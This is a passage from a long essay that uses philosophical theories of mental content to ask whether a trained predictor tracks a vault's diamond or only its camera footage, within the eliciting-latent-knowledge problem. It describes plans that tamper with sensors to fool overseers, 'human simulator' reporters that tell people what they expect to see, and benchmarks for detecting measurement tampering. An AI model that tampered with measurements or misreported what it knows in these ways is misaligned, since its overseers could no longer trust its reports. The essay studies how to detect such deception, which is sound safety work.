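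$$\Pr[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \text{same state}], \qquad \Pr[\hat m(x)\neq \hat m(x') \mid \text{different states}],$$

where *m̂* is the network after the extra training. Both are needed, because a network that gave every input the same answer would get a perfect score on the first.

In Othello, the networks generalised according to which moves were legal next, and only weakly according to the board. The crude frames reading predicts this, since on that reading two boards that allow the same next moves count as the same. In the belief-state experiments, by contrast, a transformer's activity differed between states with identical next-symbol forecasts. The results may be compatible, because a network can distinguish two states internally without relying on the difference when it learns something new.

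In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws, with masses, positions and speeds chosen to give orbits like those of known planets outside the solar system. Each simulation gave a sequence of 1,000 observations of the bodies' positions. A transformer trained on these sequences predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point.

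The network's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which solar systems they used. They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb rather than a single law.

This is strong evidence that accurate forecasts don't show that a network has found the hidden causes of its data, but it is weaker evidence about diamonds. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, and Kepler could predict orbits from their shapes alone, so the network may have had little need for forces. A diamond is also more like a planet than a force, because it is an object whose presence the network may need to track from frame to frame. The extra training also changes the network's weights, so the result reflects both what the network had already computed and what it learns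 easily.

Vafa and colleagues' method would suit the vault. We would label the four combinations of diamond and picture, and the key comparison would be between a real diamond and a picture in front of an empty pedestal. The network would need some evidence in the footage to tell them apart, such as an earlier glimpse of the thief. If it treated them alike despite such evidence, we would have reason to doubt that it relies on any variable for the diamond. If it distinguished them, and changing the variable responsible also changed what it predicted after a wipe, it would have the kind of variable to which Ryder's and Shea's arguments apply.

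## Do several sensors or viewpoints make the content distal?

The imaginary vault has many sensors, but the predictor discussed so far has only one camera, and that limitation may make the frames reading look stronger than it is. Suppose the same variable turns on when the diamond shows up in one camera, another camera, or the sound from a microphone. The diamond is present every time but none of these signals is, so perhaps the variable is about the diamond.

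Dretske, Schulte and Neander reject the first premise of the argument for the frames reading. On their theories, a state's content depends on what the system has the function of detecting or responding to when it produces the state, not on what makes the state's consumer succeed.

### From one route to two

Dretske set out his argument in a 1986 paper, "Misrepresentation". It starts from his strict standard for information. As *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a state R *indicates* a condition C if C holds and, given suitable background conditions,

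$$P(C \mid R) = 1.$$

A state can't indicate something that isn't so. To allow for error, Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating.

This doesn't settle the case of the magnetic bacteria. A bacterium's magnets indicate the sediment only by indicating the magnetic field, so if they have the function of indicating the sediment, they also have the function of indicating the field. Dretske accepts that such a creature has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

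He then considers a creature with two routes to the same thing. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson illustrates the argument with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which switches on the same state R. Suppose R has gone on in 100 encounters with snakes. In 40 of them the rat only saw the snake, in 40 it only heard the snake, and in 20 it did both. Then

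$$P(\text{snake} \mid R) = 1, \qquad P(\text{image} \mid R) = P(\text{rattle} \mid R) = 0.6.$$

So R indicates the snake without indicating either signal.

However, on all 100 occasions there was an image *or* a rattle. R indicates this disjunction as well, so an opponent can claim that the disjunction is R's content. Giving the rat more senses would only add items to the disjunction, and the opponent could still make the same claim.

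### Routes that a creature can learn

Dretske replies that some creatures can add to the list. If the rat learns that a certain smell goes with rattlesnakes, the smell starts to switch R on too. The rat can keep learning signs in this way, so R's function has always concerned the snake rather than any finite list of signals.

Someone might object that R has a definite list of triggers at any given time, so its content could be a list that changes. Garson thinks Dretske invited this objection by contrasting contents that vary over time with contents that don't. Garson prefers to appeal to functions. Kangaroo rats have a species-wide mechanism for producing R in response to whatever signals the learning process picks up, rather than to one particular list, so R's content is not a finite list at any moment.

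Philosophers disagree about whether requiring learning solves the problem. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that this requirement seems to exclude representation by innate perceptual systems, and that Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988.

Another difficulty matters more for the predictor. "Whatever signals the learning process picks up" isn't a finite list, but it doesn't mention snakes either. To conclude that the rat represents snakes, we have to know why its learning process picks up some signals and ignores the rest. The reason is plausibly the snake, because a smell that didn't go with snakes wouldn't help the rat avoid them. We can't assume that the predictor's training picks up signals for the same kind of reason.

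### Constancy

Schulte finds a similar many-to-one pattern within a single sense. Toads have midbrain cells, called T5(2) cells, that fire when a small, elongated object such as a worm moves along its own length. An object of height *h* at distance *d* covers a visual angle of

$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{h}{2d}.$$

An object 1 cm high covers 2° when it is about 29 cm away and 32° when it is less than 2 cm away, and the cells fire in both cases. Psychologists use the term *constancy* for perception that tracks a stable property while the signals from it vary widely. Schulte argues that only the object itself qualifies as the cells' normal cause, because no single type of retinal image is present whenever they normally fire.

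The disjunction objection applies here too, because the toad's retina is always stimulated in one of many ways. Schulte excludes the disjunction with a *naturalness* condition, which says that a state represents the most natural, or least disjunctive, of its normal causes. He adds an *immediacy* condition so that the content isn't too distant. In his example, insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. Redness and richness in potassium are equally natural causes of the toad's state, so Schulte says the state represents redness, the more immediate cause.

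Garson has an objection to each part of this theory:

- **Constancy.** A constancy mechanism is one way of mapping many signals onto one state, apparently always within a single sense. Schulte's argument for it is the one Dretske gave for all such mappings, including those that combine sight and sound, so Schulte has given no reason for the restriction.
- **Naturalness.** Schulte adds this condition only to get the right answer, whereas Dretske merely observes that some creatures can in fact learn new signs.
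- **Immediacy.** Redness and potassium are both properties of the insect. Choosing between them is a question about which property the toad's state attributes to the insect, not about whether the state is distal.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail. He argues that Dretske's solution isn't viable because it faces an "empirical problem" and a "problem of changing response functions". The first could arise because a toad that detects worms by an innate mechanism may be unable to learn new signs of them. The second could arise if learning changes what the rat's perceptual system has the function of responding to, since R's content might then be one list before the rat learns the smell and a longer list afterwards.

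The naturalness condition may be less arbitrary than Garson suggests. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez discusses a creature that grabs orange, round things, most of which are peaches. He shows that the creature's detector contributes equally to its fitness whether we describe it as detecting peaches or orange, round things, so the benefits alone can't determine the content. Theories that then choose whatever the detector tracks most closely tend to conclude that it represents retinal shadows or groups of neurons.

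Martínez proposes constructing the content from the candidates instead of choosing one of them. We look for a cluster of properties that occur together in nature for a reason, as colour, shape and food value do in peaches. Similarly, the readings that ten cameras produce when a diamond is in the room occur together because of the diamond. This is a reason to prefer the diamond to a long list of readings, but it comes from a theory of what kinds exist in the world, not from anything about the predictor.

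### A property that all the signals share

The many different signals that can switch a state on may have something in common. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, uses this possibility to argue that constancy doesn't exclude proximal content. He imagines a simple visual system that treats the brightest region of an image as white and classifies the other regions by comparing them with it. The system receives light from two surfaces. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that reaches it, while surface B is grey and reflects half.

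| Lighting | Light on A | Light on B | Light from A | Light from B | What looks white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B, wrongly |

The system has colour constancy, since A looks white in both even lights although the amount of light from it halves. But in both cases A's region also has a property defined by the image alone, which is being the brightest region in it. Whenever the system gets things right, this property is present as reliably as A's whiteness, so there is as much reason to say that the system's function is to respond to relative brightness in the image as to say that it is to respond to whiteness.

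Schulte could answer that being the brightest region involves a comparison, and so is less natural than being white. Balthazar replies that many relations, such as distances, are thoroughly natural, and that what gives an object its colour also involves relations. For example, whether an electron absorbs light of a given energy depends on the gap between two energy levels.

The same argument applies to any trained predictor, however many sensors it has. The network computes its variable from the readings so far by some fixed function *f*. So whenever the variable is on, the readings have the property of making *f* come out "on". The variable also depends on the diamond only through these readings, so it can never share more information with the diamond than with the full set of readings:

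$$I(\text{variable};\,\text{diamond}) \;\le\; I(\text{variable};\,\text{all readings}).$$

Extra sensors therefore don't help a purely statistical theory such as Usher's if the full set of readings is a candidate for the content. On Schulte's theory, the answer depends on *f*. If *f* amounts to "there is a bright patch in the middle of the frame", the proximal content is fairly natural. If we can state *f* only by listing millions of arrangements of pixels and sounds, the diamond is much more natural.

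### Means and ends

Neander tries to exclude proximal contents without appealing to naturalness. She accepts that a toad's visual system has the function of responding both to worms and to the light from them, because natural selection favours a means along with its end. But the system responds to the light *as a means of* responding to the worm, not the other way round. On her theory, the state represents the end, which is the worm.

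Critics have questioned whether this clause fits the rest of Neander's theory. Schulte raises a different problem with an example in which toads respond to the redness of potassium-rich insects as a means of responding to the potassium. The clause seems to make the toads' perceptual state represent potassium, but Neander wants perceptual states to represent visible properties.

The predictor's response to earlier frames can be a means of responding to the diamond, just as the toad's response to light is a means of responding to the worm. But training favours responding to the diamond only as a means of forecasting later readings. A toad that couldn't tell a worm from a picture of one would go hungry, but without wipes, training would not encourage the network to tell a real diamond from a picture of one.

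Even with this reversal, Neander's theory doesn't support the view that the network represents frames, because she holds that a state represents one of its normal causes, which excludes later sensor readings. The toad's response also has ends beyond the worm, such as food and survival, but she excludes them from the content because the visual system isn't causally sensitive to them. Still, the reversal makes the clause much less appealing, because we readily accept that the toad's visual system is for detecting worms and not light, whereas a frame predictor is for forecasting frames.

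Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, draws a different lesson from chains like these. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. Philosophers can't agree on which of these the frog represents, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. He compares this indeterminacy to vagueness, which doesn't prevent words from having meanings.

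We could say the same about the predictor, but it would be harder to accept. The candidate contents in the frog's case all concern the same insect, whereas the diamond and frames readings concern different things, and the network can be in error on one reading but not the other. Bergman himself treats patterns of light on the retina as implausible contents.

Neander's theory also implies that a variable with distal content may still not represent whether the vault's diamond is there. Neander asks which property of a worm makes the toad's cells fire by considering what would happen if we changed one property and kept the others. Balthazar explains that the cells would still fire at a piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement, but not at food without them. So they represent a small, elongated, moving thing, not a worm. Likewise, a glass copy would switch on a variable that responds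 to how the diamond looks, but a diamond inside a closed box would not. On Neander's theory, the variable then represents something like "a sparkling stone is on the pedestal". This content is distal, but the variable is still correct if a thief replaces the diamond with glass.

### Three networks

We can compare three predictors. The first has a single fixed camera. The second has ten cameras and a microphone, which records a click if anyone lifts the diamond off its pedestal. The third starts training with one camera, and the engineers keep adding other kinds of sensor, such as a heat camera and a pressure plate, as training goes on.

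| Network | Does it have an open-ended set of routes to the diamond? | What must a successful forecast match? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed camera | No. Every route is a pattern in frames from the same camera | The camera's next frame |
| Ten cameras and a microphone | No. There are many more routes, but the eleven channels are fixed | The next readings on all eleven channels |
| Sensors added during training | Yes, for as long as engineers keep adding sensors and training the network | The next readings of the sensors installed and scored at the time |

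With one camera, the case for distal content depends on how much the footage varies. Balthazar points out that a creature could have a capacity for constancy but never use it, because its ancestors lived where a given object always produced the same signal. Their visual system would then have evolved to respond to that signal as much as to the object. The predictor is in the same position if the vault's lighting never changes and the camera never moves. If the lighting varies, the variable may turn on for many different frames, which at least gives Schulte's argument a starting point.

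The second network gives the diamond reading better support. Suppose training adds up the errors on all the channels:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{11} \lVert \hat{o}_k - o_k \rVert^2.$$

If a picture of a diamond covers one camera and the pedestal is empty, a forecast that every camera will show a diamond is right about that camera but badly wrong about the other nine. So the content can't be only that camera 1 shows a diamond. There are 2,047 combinations of channels in which at least one carries a sign of the diamond. A list of them is a long substitute for a single object, but it is finite, so Dretske's reply to the disjunction objection isn't available, though Schulte's naturalness condition is.

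A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I* suggests that, to judge whether someone has identified a horse by their own standards, we should look at what they expect to see from another angle or in different light. With ten cameras, we can test the predictor in the same way, by switching the variable on and checking whether the forecasts for all ten change as they should if a diamond were there. If they do, the network uses one variable to coordinate views that have little in common as images. This would be good evidence that the variable isn't tied to one camera, although we would still be checking only forecast readings.

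Only the third network resembles Dretske's rat. As engineers add sensors, gradient descent can connect the new signals to the old variable, so no list of signals made at the start of training covers everything that may later activate it. The resemblance is incomplete because the rat carries its learning mechanism with it, while the training procedure is outside the network. Once the engineers stop changing the weights, the network can't connect new signals to the variable in this way.

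In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that theories like Dretske's, which base content on a system's history, struggle to make content determinate while allowing for error. He proposes a forward-looking theory for systems that predict. Looking forward wouldn't by itself help the diamond reading, because further training, like past training, would correct the predictor by comparing its forecasts with sensor readings.

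A more serious difference is why training picks up a new signal. Suppose engineers add a chemical sensor, but the loss still covers only the original camera. In some of the training vaults, a thief has glued a picture of a diamond over that camera's lens, and the sensor detects the glue. Because the glue is a sign that the camera will show a diamond, training may teach the network to switch on the same variable for the glue as for the real diamond. Any number of other signals could be added in this way, and their common feature would be that they help predict the camera's frames.

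If the loss also covers the new sensors, training is more likely to make the network distinguish the glue from the diamond. A heat camera or a pressure plate gives different readings when the pedestal is empty, and the network's forecasts have to match those readings too. So the number of sensors the loss covers matters more than the number of inputs.

A defender of the diamond reading could try to argue from the network's past successes. Suppose training scores only one of the ten cameras at each step, chosen at random. "Camera 3 shows a diamond" then explains only about a tenth of the successes, whereas the diamond was there for nearly all of them. Millikan wants a condition that explains past successes in the same way each time, so the diamond seems to fit her theory better than what any particular camera shows.

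But "the camera that training is about to score will show a diamond" also covers all these successes. Very different signals can share this property, just as they can share being the brightest region in Balthazar's example. It also explains each match directly, while the diamond explains the match only if that camera is recording properly. Many routes can therefore rule out any one frame pattern as the variable's content. But a consumer theorist can still reply that training rewarded the variable's use only when the forecast matched the readings, whichever route switched it on.

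## What does each answer say when the camera is tampered with?

*Sensor tampering* is any interference that stops a sensor's output from depending on the world in the usual way, such as a thief putting a picture over the lens. The choice between the diamond reading and the frames reading matters most in these cases, but how far the two readings disagree depends on what happened in training.

Suppose the diamond is gone, a picture of it covers the lens, the variable is on, and no wipe is due before the next frame. The table shows what each reading implies in four situations.

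| Situation | Diamond reading | Frames reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tampered during training | error | correct |
| Thieves tampered during training, and later frames exposed it | error | error, if the variable helps to forecast what a wipe would reveal |
| Thieves tampered during training, and no frame ever exposed it | error | correct |
| The network foresees that a plan will cause the tampering | error, though another variable may be right | correct, if the variable helps to forecast only the next frame |

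### A picture the network has never met

In the first situation, every training vault held either a diamond or an empty pedestal, and nobody covered a lens. After training, a thief takes a diamond and covers the lens before the footage begins. The variable activates, and the network correctly predicts frames that show a diamond.

We might think that this history can't favour either reading, because diamonds and frames showing diamonds always occurred together. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of labels in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They study classifiers whose training data never separate two concepts, and they call the correct way to handle new cases "fundamentally underspecified". If every husky in the training photographs stands in snow, the labels fit a husky detector and a snow detector equally well.

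The consumer theory doesn't require past occasions on which one condition held without the other. Even if no frog had ever met a pellet, the first frog to swallow one would be mistaken. If the argument for the frames reading is sound, the frames explained the predictor's past successes, and the variable is correct even when the picture misleads the owner.

Ryder's and Shea's theories differ here. On Ryder's theory this is a clear error. Only real diamonds explain how the variable became tuned, so the picture is like the dog that activates a cell tuned to cats. Shea's theory gives the diamond reading less support than usual. It supported that reading when the network combined a variable for the diamond with one for the picture, but if the network was never trained with a covered lens, nothing in its training required a variable for the picture. Unless something else, such as changing light,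 makes it separate the diamond from its appearance, it may predict the next frame directly from past frames.

### What it costs to ignore a theft

Suppose that in 1% of training episodes someone steals the diamond and puts a picture over the lens, and that an early frame shows the theft. In the other 99% the diamond stays where it is. A wipe comes near the end of 10% of episodes, whether or not there was a theft, and the network gets advance notice of it.

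We can measure what training rewards with *log loss*, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to what the camera then recorded. The unit is called a *nat*. A network that ignores the theft can do no better than forecast a diamond with probability 0.99 after every wipe. Its average loss per wiped episode is

$$0.99\,(-\ln 0.99) + 0.01\,(-\ln 0.01) \approx 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 \text{ nats}.$$

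Since only 10% of episodes have a wipe, ignoring the theft gives an average loss of 0.0056 nats per episode. A network that remembers whether there was a theft can predict an empty pedestal if there was and a diamond if there wasn't, with almost no loss. It also does better under squared error, where ignoring the theft gives a loss of about 0.0099 per wiped episode.

Most of the extra loss comes from the one episode in a thousand that has both a theft and a wipe. The forgetful network gives a probability of 0.01 to what happens in that episode, which is a loss of 4.6 nats. The pressure to remember is weak when the loss also covers everything else in the picture, so the network might not learn to do it, especially if it has little capacity to spare.

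Suppose training does pick it up, and the network acquires a variable that switches off when it sees a theft and stays off after the picture goes up. If a thief works where the camera can't see, the variable stays on while the pedestal is empty. This is an error on both readings, because the variable helps to forecast what a wipe would reveal.

The two readings agree here only if the frames reading counts how the camera *would* respond to a wipe, since nine out of ten episodes don't include one. If a wipe would expose the tampering, the owner doesn't need to care which reading is right. But the readings still disagree if a thief feeds in false footage behind the lens, because a wipe wouldn't expose that.

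### When no frame exposes the theft

Without the wipes, an early frame still shows each theft, but all the later frames show a diamond whether or not there was one. A network that remembers the theft and a network that ignores it both predict a diamond in those later frames with certainty, and both have zero loss on them. If a fraction *q* of episodes have a wipe, remembering thefts lowers the average loss by about 0.056*q* nats per episode. Frame prediction rewards a network for distinguishing a real diamond from a picture only where the frames eventually differ.

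A predictor trained without wipes may therefore have no variable for the diamond. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a post that proposes approaches to the vault problem, points out that a predictor may never calculate whether the diamond is gone if the sensor readings are the same either way. The owner might then have to extract the network's general model of the world and calculate the answer from that.

But suppose a variable labelled "diamond present" stays on after thefts. If the variable represents the diamond, it was wrong in every training episode with a theft, and training never corrected it. The consumer theory supports the view that the variable represents the frames more strongly in this case than in the case without tampering, because some past successes happened without a diamond.

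The successes with the picture have the same explanation as all the others, which is that the recorded frame matched the forecast. A defender of the diamond reading could compare them to the successes of Millikan's bees that the wind blew onto some flowers, but the bees' luck needed a separate explanation.

The verdict changes when wipes go from very rare to absent because functions depend on what actually shaped the weights, not on the odds of a wipe. If wipes come once in a million episodes, a training run of a hundred thousand episodes will probably contain none, and we should treat it like a run without wipes. Some runs will contain so few wipes that it is unclear whether they made enough difference to give the variable a new function.

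### Content as what learning would correct

On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state's content depends on how further learning would change the state. The content is the property that the state would most likely come to indicate better, in the system's environment, if properly functioning error correction revised it.

In one of Buckner's examples, a system mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, detects that they are missing, and gives more weight to quacking in future. Corrections like this bring the state triggered by the decoy closer to tracking ducks, so that state already means "duck" when the decoy triggers it. The corrections don't require foresight, because the system only compares its expectations with its present input. Buckner likewise holds that his three-year-old daughter made a mistake about cats when she called a tiger a "big kitty", because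 she was going to learn the difference.

A frog that would strike at pellets forever doesn't have contents of this kind. Buckner's slogan is "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents".

If training continues in a vault with wipes, a network that forecasts a diamond when the pedestal is empty will sometimes be wrong, and the corrections will make its variable track the diamond better. Without wipes, missing diamonds never produce an error, so training doesn't push the variable to track real diamonds rather than pictures, and its content covers both. Buckner accepts verdicts like this. He won't assign contents that go beyond what a system could ever learn to discriminate, even when theories such as Ryder's and Shea's might.

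The theory has some awkward consequences for the vault. If we moved an unchanged network from a vault without wipes to one with them, and went on training it, the content of its variable would change on the day of the move. If the engineers fix the weights before putting the network to use, nothing will correct the variable, so the network is like the frog. We could ask what further training would have done, but the answer depends on what further training we imagine. Buckner designed the theory for whole animals that go on learning as they act, so applying it to one variable in a predictor extends it.

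Still, the theory suggests an experiment. Buckner describes one that he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber on ravens, which often steal one another's hidden food. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole to see where an experimenter was hiding food. Later they hid food while a peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another raven was watching. Buckner concludes that they represented being seen, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze, because they could see no other bird.

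We could resume training the predictor in vaults with wipes, where each theft can be detected only by a new sign, such as a shadow on the wall. If the old variable came to respond to the shadow, that would suggest it was already on course to track the diamond. If training built a new variable instead, the old one probably wasn't.

### Tampering that the network foresees

Suppose the search evaluates a plan that would let a thief in and then lower a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The network correctly predicts frames that show a diamond, because it has inferred that the picture will be there. Christiano and colleagues have cases like this in mind when they say that a prediction model "knows" about tampering.

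The network may not be making a mistake. If it has separate variables for the diamond and the picture, the plan turns the diamond variable off and the picture variable on, and the forecast shows a diamond because of the picture. The diamond variable is correct on the diamond reading. It is also correct on the frames reading if it helps to forecast what a wipe would reveal. But it can't represent that the next frame shows a diamond, because it is off and would then be wrong about a frame the network forecast correctly.

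The network may also have a variable nearer the output that is on because the next frame will show a diamond. If a researcher has labelled it "diamond present", the mistake is the researcher's. Plans whose effects we understand are therefore a good test of labels. We can look for a variable that turns off when a plan removes the diamond, even though the predicted frame still shows one.

If the search considers a thousand plans and the vault carries out one, no camera will record the frames forecast for the other 999, and the thefts forecast in those plans won't happen. Both readings therefore have to make the content conditional on the vault carrying out the plan. The variable is correct on the diamond reading if the diamond would then be there, and on the frame reading if the frames would then show it. So a defender of the diamond reading can't object that the frames may never exist, since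 the thefts may never happen either.

The search also makes tampering more common than it was in training. If ten of the thousand plans tamper with the camera and produce flawless footage, while the diamond sometimes slips out of view under the other plans, the search will choose one of the ten.

### Why labels don't settle what a reporter tracks

The owner hopes the reporter will reveal tampering that the predictor foresees. People look at episodes they can understand and answer questions such as whether the diamond is there. Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs.

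Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit these answers. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If people labelled every training episode correctly, the two reporters agree on all of them and so have the same training loss. But if a plan involves tampering that no person would notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

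More labels could make things worse. Suppose the labellers miss tampering in 5 of 1,000 episodes. The direct translator's correct answers for those 5 episodes are marked wrong, while the human simulator's answers all match the labels, so training favours the human simulator.

We might try to reward some other difference between the two reporters. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more sensitively on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers. It would work out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then use the random numbers to pick one. If a person would think there was a 1% chance of a picture over the lens, it would report a picture in about one in a hundred such episodes, regardless of whether the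 diamond was there.

Daniels and colleagues propose training several classifiers at once, which must all fit the labels but disagree on some new, unlabelled cases. With two classifiers, the method finds the new cases on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. The user sets a minimum for how often they should disagree.

In the vault, one classifier might behave like the direct translator and another like the human simulator. The owner would then need only a few reliably labelled cases of tampering to choose between them. Such cases may be hard to get, but a cautious owner could instead reject any plan the classifiers disagree about.

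### Cameras that the search doesn't use

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests a way to detect tampering without a reporter. The predictor learns to forecast every camera, but the search judges plans by only some of them. Write *o* for the footage from the cameras the search uses and *u* for its score for how good that footage looks. The search then picks the plan

$$A^* = \arg\max_A \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(o_{\text{later}}) \mid do(A),\, o_{\text{earlier}}\right],$$

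where *do*(*A*) means that the vault carries out plan *A*. The *held-out* camera doesn't appear in this formula, so the search gains nothing by fooling it. If fooling it would use up resources that could make the other footage look better, the search will leave it alone. The owner can then compare the forecast for the held-out camera with the other forecasts, and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

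The held-out camera also changes what training rewards, because its frames expose thefts that no frame did before. If it films the pedestal at the end of every episode, ignoring thefts adds 0.056 nats per episode to a network's loss on that camera's forecast, ten times as much as it added with occasional wipes.

The post notes that a thief who wants to fool people has a reason to fool every camera. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, the faked footage will lack it, and the owner can check by comparing it with older footage. This fails against a thief who has the real diamond and can copy the flaw. A commenter points out that even then, some earlier readings must have led the predictor to expect tampering. Unlike the predictor, though, people haven't learned which signs matter.

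A plan can also fool the held-out camera by accident. Other commenters note that a screen far from both cameras would fool both, and that the more cameras a plan has to look good on, the more likely the search is to choose one that uses a counterfeit diamond. The comparison is hard to reuse, because if engineers keep changing the system until the mismatch disappears, they may end up with one that fools the held-out camera too.

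Keeping a camera secret may not overcome Christiano and colleagues' doubts about extra cameras, because a network that has observed the owner's habits might infer that the camera is there. Training a reporter on its footage doesn't solve the problem either, because the reporter could still be a human simulator, which would forecast every camera's footage and answer as a person who had seen it all would. Its answers would be better informed, but they still wouldn't report what the predictor has worked out.

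The owner could instead move cameras around at random during training, and later have the predictor forecast what a camera in a new place would show. But every camera in training was really there, so we don't know what the predictor would forecast for a camera it has inferred doesn't exist. And a plan that finds and tampers with every camera in the room would have tampered with that one too, so an accurate forecast would show the false picture. In an extreme case, a plan might replace everything in the room with fakes that pass any test people could run. Then no possible frame would differ, so learning to predict frames wouldn't train the network to distinguish the fakes from the real things.

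### Experiments on detecting tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a version of the vault out of short Python programs. Each program starts with a list, the "vault", that contains a diamond. Code for a protector and a robber acts on the list, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector's code rigs the shine and description measurements to indicate a diamond, and the robber then takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock.

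Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, because all the measurements indicate a diamond that isn't there. They trained a language model to predict the measurements for 5,000 trusted programs, where the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake. They then tried to turn the model into a detector of fake positives without using the true labels for the untrusted set. A detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

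One of their methods relies on failed tampering. In 15% of the untrusted programs, some measurements indicated a diamond and others didn't. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the model's activity on these programs from its activity on trusted ones, then applied it to programs where every measurement was positive. They hoped that successful tampering would leave similar traces in the model.

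They also built three datasets from other kinds of text. The middle column gives a similar ranking score for how well the model predicted individual measurements.

| Dataset | Predicting measurements | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with a diamond | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI that has to convince an auditor it made a profit | 0.92 | The failed-tampering probe did best, but was far from perfect |
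| Texts rewritten according to a list of conditions | 0.84 | The failed-tampering probe beat the baselines, but not by enough to match a probe trained on the truth |
| Programs that pass their tests but may be wrong | 0.77 | No method beat the simplest baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how well the methods did on the diamond programs. It reports in the results section that none came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in the discussion it describes some as almost matching that probe.

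In the diamond programs and the stories, failed tampering sometimes left strong evidence behind, much as a wipe exposes an empty pedestal. The methods did worse on the rewritten texts and the tested programs, which had no such evidence. This fits the loss calculation but supports it only weakly, because the models were also worse at predicting the measurements in those datasets. Roger and colleagues were unsure why the methods failed.

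The models had also learned from large amounts of code or other text before they saw any measurements, so they were not pure predictors of measurements. They were small language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and may already have learned to follow objects through a program. Also, nobody had optimised the programs to evade detection, as a search over plans might.

In a post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team guessed that detecting tampering is the most important and tractable part of eliciting latent knowledge. A follow-up, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than solving the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Daniels and colleagues later reported competitive results on the benchmark without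 using any measurements from the untrusted set. They describe this as an early application of their method.

### Does the owner need content at all?

All these detectors test for information in a network's activity, whatever that activity represents. In his post *Teleosemantics!*, Demski accepts the teleosemantic view that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. But he thinks that in eliciting latent knowledge, we may plausibly care about the raw information that a state carries.

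This is attractive in cases like the vault without wipes, where some by-product of the network's processing might keep a trace of each theft. The trace would have no function, so on the consumer theory it wouldn't be about the diamond, but a probe could still use it to detect whether the diamond is there.

If the trace separates thefts from other episodes perfectly, it carries 0.056 nats of information about the diamond. A network that ignores thefts has an average loss of the same size in a wiped episode, because log loss rises by the amount of information the network fails to use. Training rewards the network for using this information when there are wipes, but the information may be present even without them. So the owner's project could succeed even if the frames reading is right about every variable the network uses.

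But finding information about the theft in the network isn't enough. The early frame carries at least as much of that information as anything the network computes from it, and the owner already has that frame. The owner still needs the information in a form that a simple probe can extract and a person can recognise. The amount of information also depends on which cases we consider. A trace that separated thefts from other episodes in training may not do so for the plans that the search picks, and we can't measure how well it does without knowing which of those plans tamper.

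Demski doesn't think information is enough for every purpose. Mutual information is symmetric, so a map and its territory carry the same amount of information about each other. Yet the map is about the territory and not the other way round, because the map-maker optimised the map to fit the territory. He also argues that to police the honesty of AI systems, we need to understand what makes one honest or deceptive. If a reporter answers that the diamond is safe when the pedestal is empty, the owner can use a measure of information to judge how far to trust such answers. But whether the reporter mistranslated the predictor, or faithfully passed on a variable that was only ever about frames, depends on what the variable represents.

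## Could a different training signal give a variable the function of tracking the diamond?

The argument for the frames reading depends on what training scores, so engineers could try training the network on something else, such as people's judgments about whether the diamond is there or readings from a scale under the pedestal. But a training procedure has to compute its signal from some measurement, and it seems that any measurement can mislead about whether the diamond is there, as the frames do when a picture covers the lens.

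Write *w* for the state of the vault, *m*(*w*) for what the measurement gives, and *ŷ* for the network's output. The loss then has the form

$$L = \ell(\hat{y},\, m(w)).$$

If two vaults produce the same footage and the same measurement, the network's weights change identically in both, whatever else differs between them. If the diamond weighs 40 grams, a 40-gram lump of lead produces the same measurement, so the later layers succeed with the lead too. By the reasoning that led to the frames reading, the scale's measurement explains their success, and the diamond matters only because it presses on the scale. On this *measurement objection*, a new signal only changes the content from frames to another measurement.

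### Flies and sweet tastes

Natural selection seems to escape the objection because the fly itself nourishes the frog, and this benefit doesn't depend on a score. A frog that mistakes a pellet for a fly still goes hungry.

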